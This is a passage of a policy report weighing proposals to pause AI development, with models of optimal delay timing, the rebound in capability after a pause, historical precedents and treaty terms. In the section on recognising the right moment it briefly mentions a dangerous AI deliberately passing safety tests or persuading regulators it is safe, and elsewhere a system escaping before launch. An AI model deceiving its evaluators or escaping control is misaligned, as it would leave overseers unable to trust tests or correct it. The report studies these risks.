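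The AI Futures Project shares the concern about an overhang, warning that a long agreement could leave "dry tinder", including large amounts of compute that developers aren't using for AI research. This could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. For this reason, *AI 2040* includes a threat the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. If that threat failed, a ten-year delay could end in the kind of jump Belrose feared.

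### A halt until the problem is solved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think a year or two of work on current systems would not be nearly enough. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, humanity will go extinct. On that view, careful work by responsible companies can't make the risk acceptable.

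MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and put in place adequate protection. The AI Futures Project calls this proposal Plan S. It notes that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent and raises the question of how governments should respond to even that much danger, so its argument doesn't depend on extinction being certain.

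MIRI's plan and Plan A could both last indefinitely, but Plan A lets AI reach expert level in the meantime and relies on it to do alignment research. If no current technique can produce trustworthy AI, that research would be done by systems nobody should trust. Carlsmith notes that people who are very pessimistic about alignment may want to give up advanced AI altogether, or to improve human abilities first so that better researchers can attempt the problem.

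Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years. He doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, because many groups might try to build AI, political leaders change, and research on methods is hard to restrict. He also warns against demanding something close to proof of safety before development resumes. Wars, pandemics and ordinary deaths continue during a pause, and safe superintelligence might have prevented some of them. By his rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects researchers to achieve that reduction for years, but perhaps not for decades.

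A short pause could also be the first stage of a long one. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

### How hard alignment would have to be

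Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment research would take if most of the effort went into it. The figures in the table are invented to match Greenblatt's 30 percent risk of takeover, which falls by half after two years. They are based on the simplifying assumption that an AI takeover happens if and only if developers build far superhuman AI before researchers have done enough alignment work.

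| Research needed to build far superhuman AI safely | Chance | Risk left after the longest time in the row |
|---|---|---|
| A few months at most | 70% | 30% |
| Longer, up to 2 years | 15% | 15% |
| 2 to 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| More than 10 years, or entirely new techniques | 5% | Unknown |

Amodei's hope that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk makes sense if most of the danger lies in the second row. He wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, so he gives more weight to the third row. Plan A would allow the time needed to learn how.

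Yudkowsky and Soares put almost all the probability in the last row, at least for AI built with techniques like today's. If they are right, Greenblatt's two-year pause would give people two more years but barely reduce the risk. At the other extreme, Barnett estimates a 4 percent chance of extinction, which leaves little risk for any pause to remove. A pause of fixed length removes the most risk if alignment is too hard to solve in a few months but manageable in the time gained.

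A pause that lasts until the problem is solved doesn't require guessing the right length in advance, but someone still has to recognise when the problem is solved. If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, researchers need to find reliable ways to test safety as well as achieve it. Otherwise, governments could restart development too soon or continue the pause long after the danger has passed.

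## The case that the timing of a pause decides its value

A year of extra safety research may achieve much more if researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves than if they can study only systems that barely resemble them. People who stress this difference care more about when a pause starts than about how long it lasts. In 2023, they mostly opposed an immediate pause and wanted to save it for later.

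Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described one proposal as the "surgical pause". Under it, developers would pause just before dangerous AI becomes possible, because alignment researchers do better work when they have more advanced AI to experiment on. The pause would last no longer than the developers' lead over less careful rivals. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of building dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West should then pause for just under two years, which gives researchers as much time as possible while the West still finishes first.

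A leading company could do this alone, by using its lead to work on safety. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, though he found some such promises more believable than others. But the lead may be tiny. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. Carlsmith points out that a company gains little time this way if all its rivals are racing too, even if each of them is racing to gain a lead to use for safety later.

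Agreements could extend the time available for a pause. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

### How long to wait before launching

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to calculate how long to delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will die of the disease without it. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die while waiting.

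His models count only people alive now. In them, disaster means that everyone dies when superintelligence is launched, which is narrower than this report's definition of catastrophe.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

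People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, and m1 the rate after a successful launch. The launch risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate k a year, so that after t years it is p = p0·e^(−kt). A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p)/m1

The first term counts the years lived during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the point at which another year of waiting no longer helps:

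k·p = m0·(1 − p) − m1

The left side is the yearly fall in launch risk. The right side is the cost of waiting, which comes from people who die before a launch they would have survived. The model subtracts m1 because a year spent waiting is still a year of life. Solving for p gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

If the initial launch risk, p0, is above p*, the best wait is (1/k) × ln(p0/p*) years. If it is below p*, it is best to launch at once. This matches the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A, which uses r instead of k.

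This example uses his death rates, m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, and a starting risk of 50 percent. If k = 0.1, then p* = 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent, and the best wait is about nine and a half years. If k = 0.69, which halves the risk every year, p* is about 3.4 percent and the best wait is just under four years.

The waits in the table are Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50 percent, and the middle column is calculated from the formula. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to k = 0.105, so the wait is slightly shorter than in the example above.

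| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. If research cuts the launch risk by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have survived the launch, a loss of about 1.2 points. If research cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, one year of waiting removes nearly all of it, so waiting longer gains little. The optimal wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8 percent a year.

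Bostrom also tries versions in which people value later years less, expect life after a launch to be twice as good, or dislike gambling with their lives. If risk falls 10 percent a year, these change the best wait from 9.4 years to between 6.7 and 11.3 years. His assumptions about death rates matter more. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait with k = 0.1 would be about 20 years.

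Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. Bostrom's rate gives an average of 40 remaining years only because his model keeps it constant. For most people, the real rate starts low and rises with age. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a wait of a few years, but too low for a wait of several decades. Using it in the formula lengthens the wait from nine and a half years to about 21 when k = 0.1, but only from about four years to six when k = 0.69. Bostrom's case for a short delay is therefore fairly solid if safety research goes quickly, but much weaker if it goes slowly.

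### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom's later model no longer assumes that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Before developers have a system capable enough to launch as superintelligence, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over to it. Once the system exists, they can test it directly, adjust it while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own research.

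He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. By then, he expects researchers to have solved the easier problems, so progress would return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

Some invented rates show how this affects a pause. The launch risk is 50 percent when the system is ready.

| Stage after the system is ready | Length | k | Risk at the end |
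|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid safety progress | 3 months | 3 | 24% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 0.7 | 12% |
| Ordinary progress | 5 years | 0.1 | 7% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 0.01 | |

With Bostrom's death rates, waiting is worthwhile until the end of the second stage, when the risk has fallen to 12 percent. In the third stage, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19 percent, so the best pause lasts 15 months. That pause reduces the risk by 38 percentage points. If developers had instead paused for 15 months before the system existed, with research proceeding at the ordinary rate, and then launched the system as soon as it was ready, the risk would have fallen by only 6 points, to 44 percent.

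Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, the best pause at this stage often lasts months or a few years. When he also lets people choose how quickly to build the system, speeding up is sometimes best because the rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

This advice depends on safety research speeding up as much as he assumes, and he has no measurements showing that it would. Belrose and Amodei partly support the assumption, since both think researchers learn much more from capable models than from weak ones. But if today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones, researchers could make much of the rapid progress now, and there would be less reason to save the pause for later. If alignment requires entirely new techniques, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, access to the finished system might not speed up research much.

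Bostrom's pause also starts later than Alexander's. Alexander would stop just before anyone builds dangerous AI, while Bostrom would build the system and then delay its full deployment. In Bostrom's calculations, all the danger from the system comes at launch. But the system might escape before then, or someone might steal it. If keeping it added a risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk in the example would be about 24 percent after the 15-month pause. That is still much less than 50 percent, but twice the calculated risk. Stopping earlier would avoid this danger, but nobody could test the actual system during the pause.

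Bostrom recognises that AI may not launch at a single moment, and expects his reasoning to apply to a gradual launch too. Waiting would do more harm if weaker AI made the world more dangerous in the meantime, but doubling the ordinary death rate in his model shortens the best pause only modestly. Carlsmith notes that growing biological danger is also a reason to pause earlier, while waiting is still safer.

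### Counting future generations

People alive today have a special reason to hurry, because they will otherwise die of old age. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose or less time to wait, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

Carlsmith calls the exclusion of future people from Bostrom's model "a morally glaring omission". He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. If it did, people should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they aren't.

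Bostrom says he leaves the question of future generations for other work, but in a footnote he describes a model, published by Binder in 2021, that addresses it. Binder weighs the background risk faced while waiting against the one-off risk from superintelligence. In the model, waiting is worthwhile until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background risk.

Suppose some disaster other than superintelligence ends civilisation at a rate b a year, and a successful launch removes that danger. If people launch after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

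e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

Waiting increases this chance as long as 1 − p, the probability of a successful launch, grows by a larger proportion each year than b. If the launch risk falls at a constant rate k, waiting stops paying at

p* = b/(b + k)

This is Bostrom's formula with b in place of m0, and with m1 set to zero. The numbers differ in size. Ordinary deaths don't stop future generations from existing, so a year's delay harms humanity much less than it harms the people alive during it.

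Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a century. With k = 0.1, waiting is then worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the wait is 39 years, compared with nine and a half in Bostrom's calculation. With k = 0.69, it is about eight and a half years instead of four.

A 39-year wait depends on researchers cutting the risk by about a tenth every year, which is hard to believe if the easier problems come first. In the four-stage example, with Carlsmith's figure for background risk, it is worth waiting until the end of the third stage. The pause then lasts six years and three months instead of 15 months, and the final risk is 7 percent instead of 12.

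Alexander is much more worried about a future without AI. In 2023 he guessed that humanity had at least a 50 percent chance of being dead or in severe decline within a century. If safe superintelligence would remove all of that danger, the background risk is about 0.7 percent a year. With the same four stages, the best pause is still six years and three months. In this example, the best length depends more on when safety research slows down than on whether the background risk is 0.1 or 0.7 percent. Carlsmith adds that the first years after a successful launch might still be dangerous, in which case waiting does less harm than these formulas suggest.

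### Recognising the right moment

Alexander saw the obvious problem with a surgical pause, which is that people may not know when dangerous AI is close or how far ahead the more careful developers are. He says its supporters suggest being very conservative about both. But that means starting earlier and assuming a smaller lead, which makes the surgical pause more like the short, early pause it was meant to improve on.

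Pausing too late could also be worse than pausing too early. Developers who pause a year early waste some of the pause and, as Bostrom warns, perhaps some of the public's patience, but if they pause too late, they may already have lost control. If the last stretch of development takes only a few months, as Greenblatt expects, the right moment could pass while governments are still discussing whether to act.

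In one of Bostrom's models, people don't set a launch date in advance but decide whether to launch after each of a series of safety tests. The system's initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

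Testing improves the expected result in every version he reports, but the model assumes that dangerous systems don't deliberately pass the tests. Alexander mentions the fear that a superintelligent AI might convince regulators it was safe. People would learn very little from such a system passing. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Knowing when to stop waiting could be just as hard. Bostrom suggests that decision-makers might postpone a launch each time the planned date arrived, like someone who means to go swimming but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could delay for much too long.

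Carlsmith, writing in March 2026, thinks the idea of one large pause is misleading. He would prefer restraint throughout development, with developers required to meet safety standards before moving to each new level of capability. Regulators could change the standards as they learned more, or if projects outside the rules were catching up. Nobody would then have to identify the perfect moment to pause, though regulators would need usable standards at every level.

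### Preparing for a late pause

A short pause at the last moment requires a lot of preparation. Governments would need legal powers and a way to check that companies had stopped, and rivals would need a reason to stop too. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option to slow down is strong, even for people who aren't yet convinced that anyone should use it.

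*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar order of events in a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt". Countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. They may later use that ability to halt frontier development worldwide, until the field has good reason to believe progress can resume without catastrophe.

Governments may not be able to put off this preparation until the danger is obvious. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events and changes in AI development that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

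The first half of Bostrom's advice, to reach the dangerous system quickly, leaves governments less time to prepare for the pause that is supposed to make it safe, and his calculations don't account for this. In the example with four stages, the 15-month pause lowers the launch risk from 50 percent to 12 percent. If building the system a year sooner makes the pause 10 percentage points less likely to happen, the average launch risk rises by about 3.8 points. At Bostrom's own death rate, 2.5 percent of the population would die during the extra year of waiting, and some of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. So even if only people alive today count, hurrying would do more harm than good.

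## How fast AI would advance once a pause ended

A one-year pause delays dangerous AI by a full year only if developers advance no faster after the pause than they did before it. They would probably advance faster, because by then they could have more chips, better methods and more money for a single training run, each of which would help them reach dangerous systems sooner. These resources grow at different rates, and a pause would slow the growth of some much more than others.

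### Chips and data centres

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly 6 times. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is still slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown a little faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

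The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster still, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better ones and training for longer. They can't stockpile training time, so the growth in chips is a better guide to how much compute would build up during a pause. However, a developer could also devote a larger share of its chips to the first training run afterwards.

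Supporters of delay expect investment in chips to fall if frontier training stops, while their critics expect customers of existing models to keep demand high. The effect depends largely on the length of the pause, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the large sites that would open during a one-year pause are already under construction. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the current record. If a one-year pause started in early 2027, Hyperion would reach that size at about the time the pause ended.

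Total compute would also keep growing even if chip sales didn't. Suppose sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for several years and stop growing on the day a pause begins. Chips sold over the next year would add about 92 percent to the installed stock, so total compute would nearly double, compared with growing 2.5-fold without the pause. Even if sales fell by half, total compute would rise by about 46 percent. These figures ignore chips that wear out. Lower investment would therefore do little to limit the stock of chips in a pause of a year or less, but it could make a very large difference in a pause of five years.

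### Better methods

Progress in methods has no equally direct measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running AI models to reach a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that chips give 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, which would leave a yearly fall by a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 from other causes. Better methods probably explain most of it, but changes in companies' profit margins would also affect prices. These figures also cover the cost of running models, while a rebound depends more on the cost of training them.

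People disagree about whether methods would keep improving if developers couldn't run large experiments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes they would. He expects better algorithms and training data to keep making AI more capable under any agreement that limits the compute used in a training run. This view fits Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's delay of pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

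But *Cruxes for overhang* points out that some methods work, or are worth using, only at large scale. Researchers limited to small models might never discover these, and couldn't be sure that the methods they did discover would work in a much larger system. It also gives reasons to doubt that a developer could improve its methods faster by moving people and money from large training runs. Those people's skills may not transfer, and a developer that could easily have improved its methods faster would presumably have done so already.

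The same essay considers how good a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4, but does not reach an answer. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, most of the progress came from compute, and developers with a large stock of unused chips could catch up almost at once after a pause. If it would have been much worse, most of the progress came from what researchers learned in between, partly by training a series of ever larger models, and they would still have to learn such things after a pause.

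AI may now help researchers find new methods during a pause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Most pauses would leave researchers free to use existing agents. Heavier use doesn't prove that researchers discover more, but it makes the slow progress of earlier years a less reliable guide to progress during a pause. Unless the rules limited all the compute companies use for research, and not only the largest training runs, methods would probably keep improving through most pauses, though more slowly.

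### Willingness to spend

The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year. If a pause interrupted that trend, developers might afterwards be willing to pay for a training run several times more expensive than any before it. They would have a reason to save for one if they knew when the pause would end, and customers would keep paying for existing models in the meantime.

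Money may already be getting tighter, though. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need loans, new investors or savings to keep expanding at the same rate. A pause would give lenders less reason to fund data centres, because it would make their most ambitious use illegal.

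*Cruxes for overhang* adds that progress in AI helps to pay for more progress. New capabilities bring in revenue, attract investors and help to recruit and keep talented people. A pause interrupts all of this, so the money available at the end is likely to fall short of the old trend. Of the three stocks, money depends most on what people expect. Investors may prepare for the restart if they think a pause will end on time, but they will put their money elsewhere if they suspect it will be permanent.

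### Whether a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute

The forum commenter who predicted training runs 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause based this partly on the assumption that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, which is far too high. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), which comes to 3.3 times over three years (2.5 to 4.6 times). Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even three years at that faster rate would give only 8 times. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 from 2016, so nine years of progress fell well short of what the commenter expected in three.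 Epoch AI works from peak speeds and estimated prices, and the gain on a particular task can differ a lot, but hardly by enough to make a 64-fold gain in three years plausible.

The commenter's other guesses look better. He assumed that methods improve fourfold a year, which is within the range of 3.4 to 6.7 for running models, and that spending doubles each year, which is slower than the recent trend. With 3.3 in place of his 64, the first run after the pause could be about 1,700 times larger, counting better methods as extra compute.

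Without a pause, training compute growing 5 times a year and methods improving at his rate would produce a combined gain of about 8,000 times over three years, or 13 doublings. A jump of 1,700 times is 10.7 doublings, so developers would recover most of the lost ground at once. His original figure of 32,000 would put them ahead of where they would have been without a pause, which makes little sense unless the pause itself speeds up progress. Even the 1,700 figure holds only if a three-year pause slows neither the improvement in methods nor the growth in spending, and if a developer could use such a run well without having trained anything in between.

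### A model of the climb after a pause

Multiplying the stocks shows how large the first training run could be, but estimating the net delay also requires a model of how compute becomes capability. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, provides one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models a single frontier developer during the *takeoff period*, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

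Capability, written F, rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. The developer has total compute K and uses a share x of it for capability research. The speed of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) stands for the help that AI of capability F gives to researchers. Gan assumes that AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start would with the same compute. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. He assumes that compute doubles every 6 months, so the research speed it supports doubles every 12. At full speed, half of compute goes to capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

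Now suppose that the developer pauses for the first 12 months. AI's help with research depends on how capable the AI is and not on the date, so the developer needs the same total contribution from compute with or without the pause. If speed is measured relative to month 0, compute alone supports a speed of 2^(t/12) in month t. Over 18 months, this adds up to

(12/ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7

which means that the developer needs as much from its compute as 31.7 months at the initial speed would supply. After a 12-month pause, it restarts at twice that speed, because it now has four times the compute. It finishes in the month T for which

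(12/ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 2) = 31.7

This gives T ≈ 23.2 months. The 12-month pause causes a net delay of only 5.2 months, because the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18.

Gan's general formula for the net delay from a pause of d months at the start is

D = (12/ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^(d/12) − 1) × 2^(−18/12)]

The table applies it to pauses of different lengths.

| Pause | Climb after the pause | Net delay | Share of the pause kept |
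|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16.1 months | 1.1 months | 37% |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 39% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 44% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 52% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 60% |

Without a pause, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. Faster progress after a pause can save at most those 18 months, so longer pauses keep more of their length as net delay. But longer pauses also shorten this transition, to less than four months after a three-year pause.

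The net delay also depends on the level of capability considered. After a 12-month pause at the start, the first gain in capability arrives 12 months late. The halfway point arrives about 6 months late, in month 21.1 instead of 15.1, and the end of the takeoff period arrives 5.2 months late. The developer makes up time mostly early in the takeoff, when progress would otherwise have been slow. A rival therefore has a year to catch up, even though the pause delays the most capable systems by less than half that.

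In Gan's model, a pause causes a longer net delay if it starts later. If the same 12-month pause began in month 15, the takeoff period would end about 10.6 months late, because the developer would have little progress left to make at the faster pace after the pause. Bostrom prefers late pauses because safety researchers would learn more from them, but in the model late pauses would lose less time to the rebound even if researchers learned at the same rate throughout.

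Limiting the share of compute that the developer may use for capability research after the restart can completely prevent the rebound. After the 12-month pause, the developer has four times as much compute. If it may use only one eighth of that for capability research, instead of one half, it has as much research compute as it had at the beginning. At every later stage, it also has the same amount as it would have had at that stage without the pause. The climb then takes the full 18 months, and the developer reaches every level of capability 12 months late. It can use the rest of the compute for customers or safety research.

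These results are only as reliable as their inputs, which are assumptions and judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan himself chose the growth of compute, the square root and the tenfold help from AI. He alone wrote this paper and its companion, *Agreements Have a Clock*, both working papers dated November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the drafts, and says he checked everything it produced.

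The net delay depends heavily on the inputs. Gan cites the growth of compute in individual training runs to support the 6-month doubling time. If the developer's total compute doubles only every 9 months, as world chip sales do, a 12-month pause produces a net delay of 6.7 months instead of 5.2. The length of the takeoff period matters more. The net delay is about 8.1 months if the takeoff would have lasted only 9 months, and 2.0 months if it would have lasted 36, which Gan treats as a slow case. A longer takeoff gives the developer more time to benefit from its extra chips.

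The biggest omission in Gan's model is better methods, because the model assumes that nothing researchers discover during a pause makes the restart faster. Suppose instead that their discoveries triple what a given amount of research compute achieves. That figure is invented, but it isn't extreme for a year's work. The developer then restarts at 3.5 times its original speed and finishes in month 19.3, only 1.3 months late.

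On the other hand, the model assumes that the developer can use all its new chips efficiently from the first day. A developer out of practice with large training runs might begin with mistakes and failed runs, which would lengthen the delay. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which is much more plausible for a short pause than a long one.

### Precedents from other technologies

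If rebounds after a pause are common, other technologies should have had them. Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and found none.

He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, mainly from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries on how the costs and output of technologies changed over time, and from 21 case studies of sudden progress that AI Impacts had collected. He was looking for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the recovery had to come from better inputs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

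The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into more urgent work, and apart from a record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Engines improved enormously in the meantime. Once airliners used jet engines, private buyers could get them fairly easily, and in 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. The record rose extremely fast over the next two years, though it didn't quite reach the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on these cars. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

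Progress in two other technologies slowed and then sped up, as AI progress might after a pause. The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, where earlier ones had mostly needed one, and then it caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. But nobody had held either technology back, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a government stops progress and then allows it again.

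US Prohibition is a better test of a ban because it lasted from 1920 to 1933, while industry improved and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcoholic drinks before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly.

US battleship construction looks more like a rebound after a pause. A 1922 treaty barred the Navy from starting new battleships, and a later treaty extended the ban to the end of 1936. Engines and ship design improved in the meantime, and the Navy commissioned ten battleships between 1941 and 1944. But war drove that programme, and a country arming for war would probably have built quickly after any lull.

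Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists in the United States stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. A ban also destroys excitement about a new technology. Investors leave, and so do talented people, who take longer to come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a lower one, though he still thinks an overhang is plausible enough to worry about.

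His search makes a complete rebound seem less like the natural result of a pause. But it includes very few cases in which a government stopped a technology, an important input kept improving quickly, and the government then lifted every restriction. His first explanation is also about politics. It is a reason to think that governments won't lift a ban all at once, but it doesn't help predict how fast AI would advance if they did.

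AI may also differ from the technologies he studied because developers can improve it so much by adding compute. A brewery with ten times as many vats makes more beer, but the beer is no better. According to Epoch AI, training with more compute and data has consistently produced better AI systems, and the compute available for training is growing several times faster than most industrial inputs ever do. *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that a good historical comparison exists, since it would need an input that played the same role as training compute, grew steadily and then stopped growing for an outside reason. The land speed record may be the closest comparison, because a much better engine was available when drivers returned, and progress did jump.

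Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts couldn't slow engine development. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. A long pause that really reduced demand could slow the development of both, but one that left customers free to use existing models might not.

### Terms that limit a rebound

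Negotiators can reduce the rebound by agreeing in advance on how the limits will be lifted. Finke warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date and developers are confident it won't be renewed, they can spend the last months preparing a surge. A known date also lets everyone who wants the limits lifted focus their lobbying on the same moment. Finke would instead raise the limit on training compute gradually, taking each step only once a condition is met. *Cruxes for overhang* similarly favors a gradual increase, or safety checks on each training run, over lifting the limit all at once.

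Countries might also leave an agreement early. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He chose this period so that the remaining members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. It would also give everyone some warning of a sudden restart.

A limit on all research compute is stricter than a ceiling on individual training runs, which lets developers use the rest of their new chips for experiments. The one-eighth rule in Gan's example works like a ceiling that starts at the pre-pause amount and then rises at the old rate. Freezing the number of chips during the pause would have the same effect on timing, because the developer would restart with the compute it had when it stopped.

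The table shows the net delay, calculated from Gan's equations, from a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period under several rules. The last column also assumes that methods found during the pause triple what research compute can achieve, which is an invented figure.

| Compute allowed for capability research after the pause | Net delay, methods unchanged | Net delay, better methods |
|---|---|---|
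| One half | 5.2 months | 1.3 months |
| One quarter | 8.4 months | 3.7 months |
| One eighth | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| One half, with no new chips during the pause | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| One twenty-fourth | 18.7 months | 12 months |

Limits on compute are much less effective if methods keep improving. To preserve the full year, regulators would then have to cut the share to one twenty-fourth, and to choose that number they would need to know how much methods had improved. If they overestimated the improvement, they would slow development more than they intended. They could instead adjust the limit after the restart, tightening it if new systems were more capable than expected for their compute.

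Gan acknowledges another weakness of limiting research to a share of a developer's compute. A developer limited to one eighth can still increase its research compute by buying more chips and using most of them to serve customers. An absolute limit avoids this. Under either kind of limit, inspectors must distinguish capability research from safety research, which is difficult because the two often overlap.

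Chip limits are easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and visit data centres. But a freeze would have to cover sites already under construction, or a year's worth of new data centres would open anyway. A freeze would also take compute away from customers, who could have used most of the new chips without speeding up frontier development. Limiting research compute while letting the total grow therefore does less harm to the public, if governments can enforce it.

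The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum age for the models that companies use in their own research, which would also counteract a rebound. In Gan's version, the rule slows research most when capability has recently risen fastest, because the newest model researchers may use is then furthest behind the newest one they have in capability. It would therefore slow a developer advancing rapidly after a pause more than one advancing steadily.

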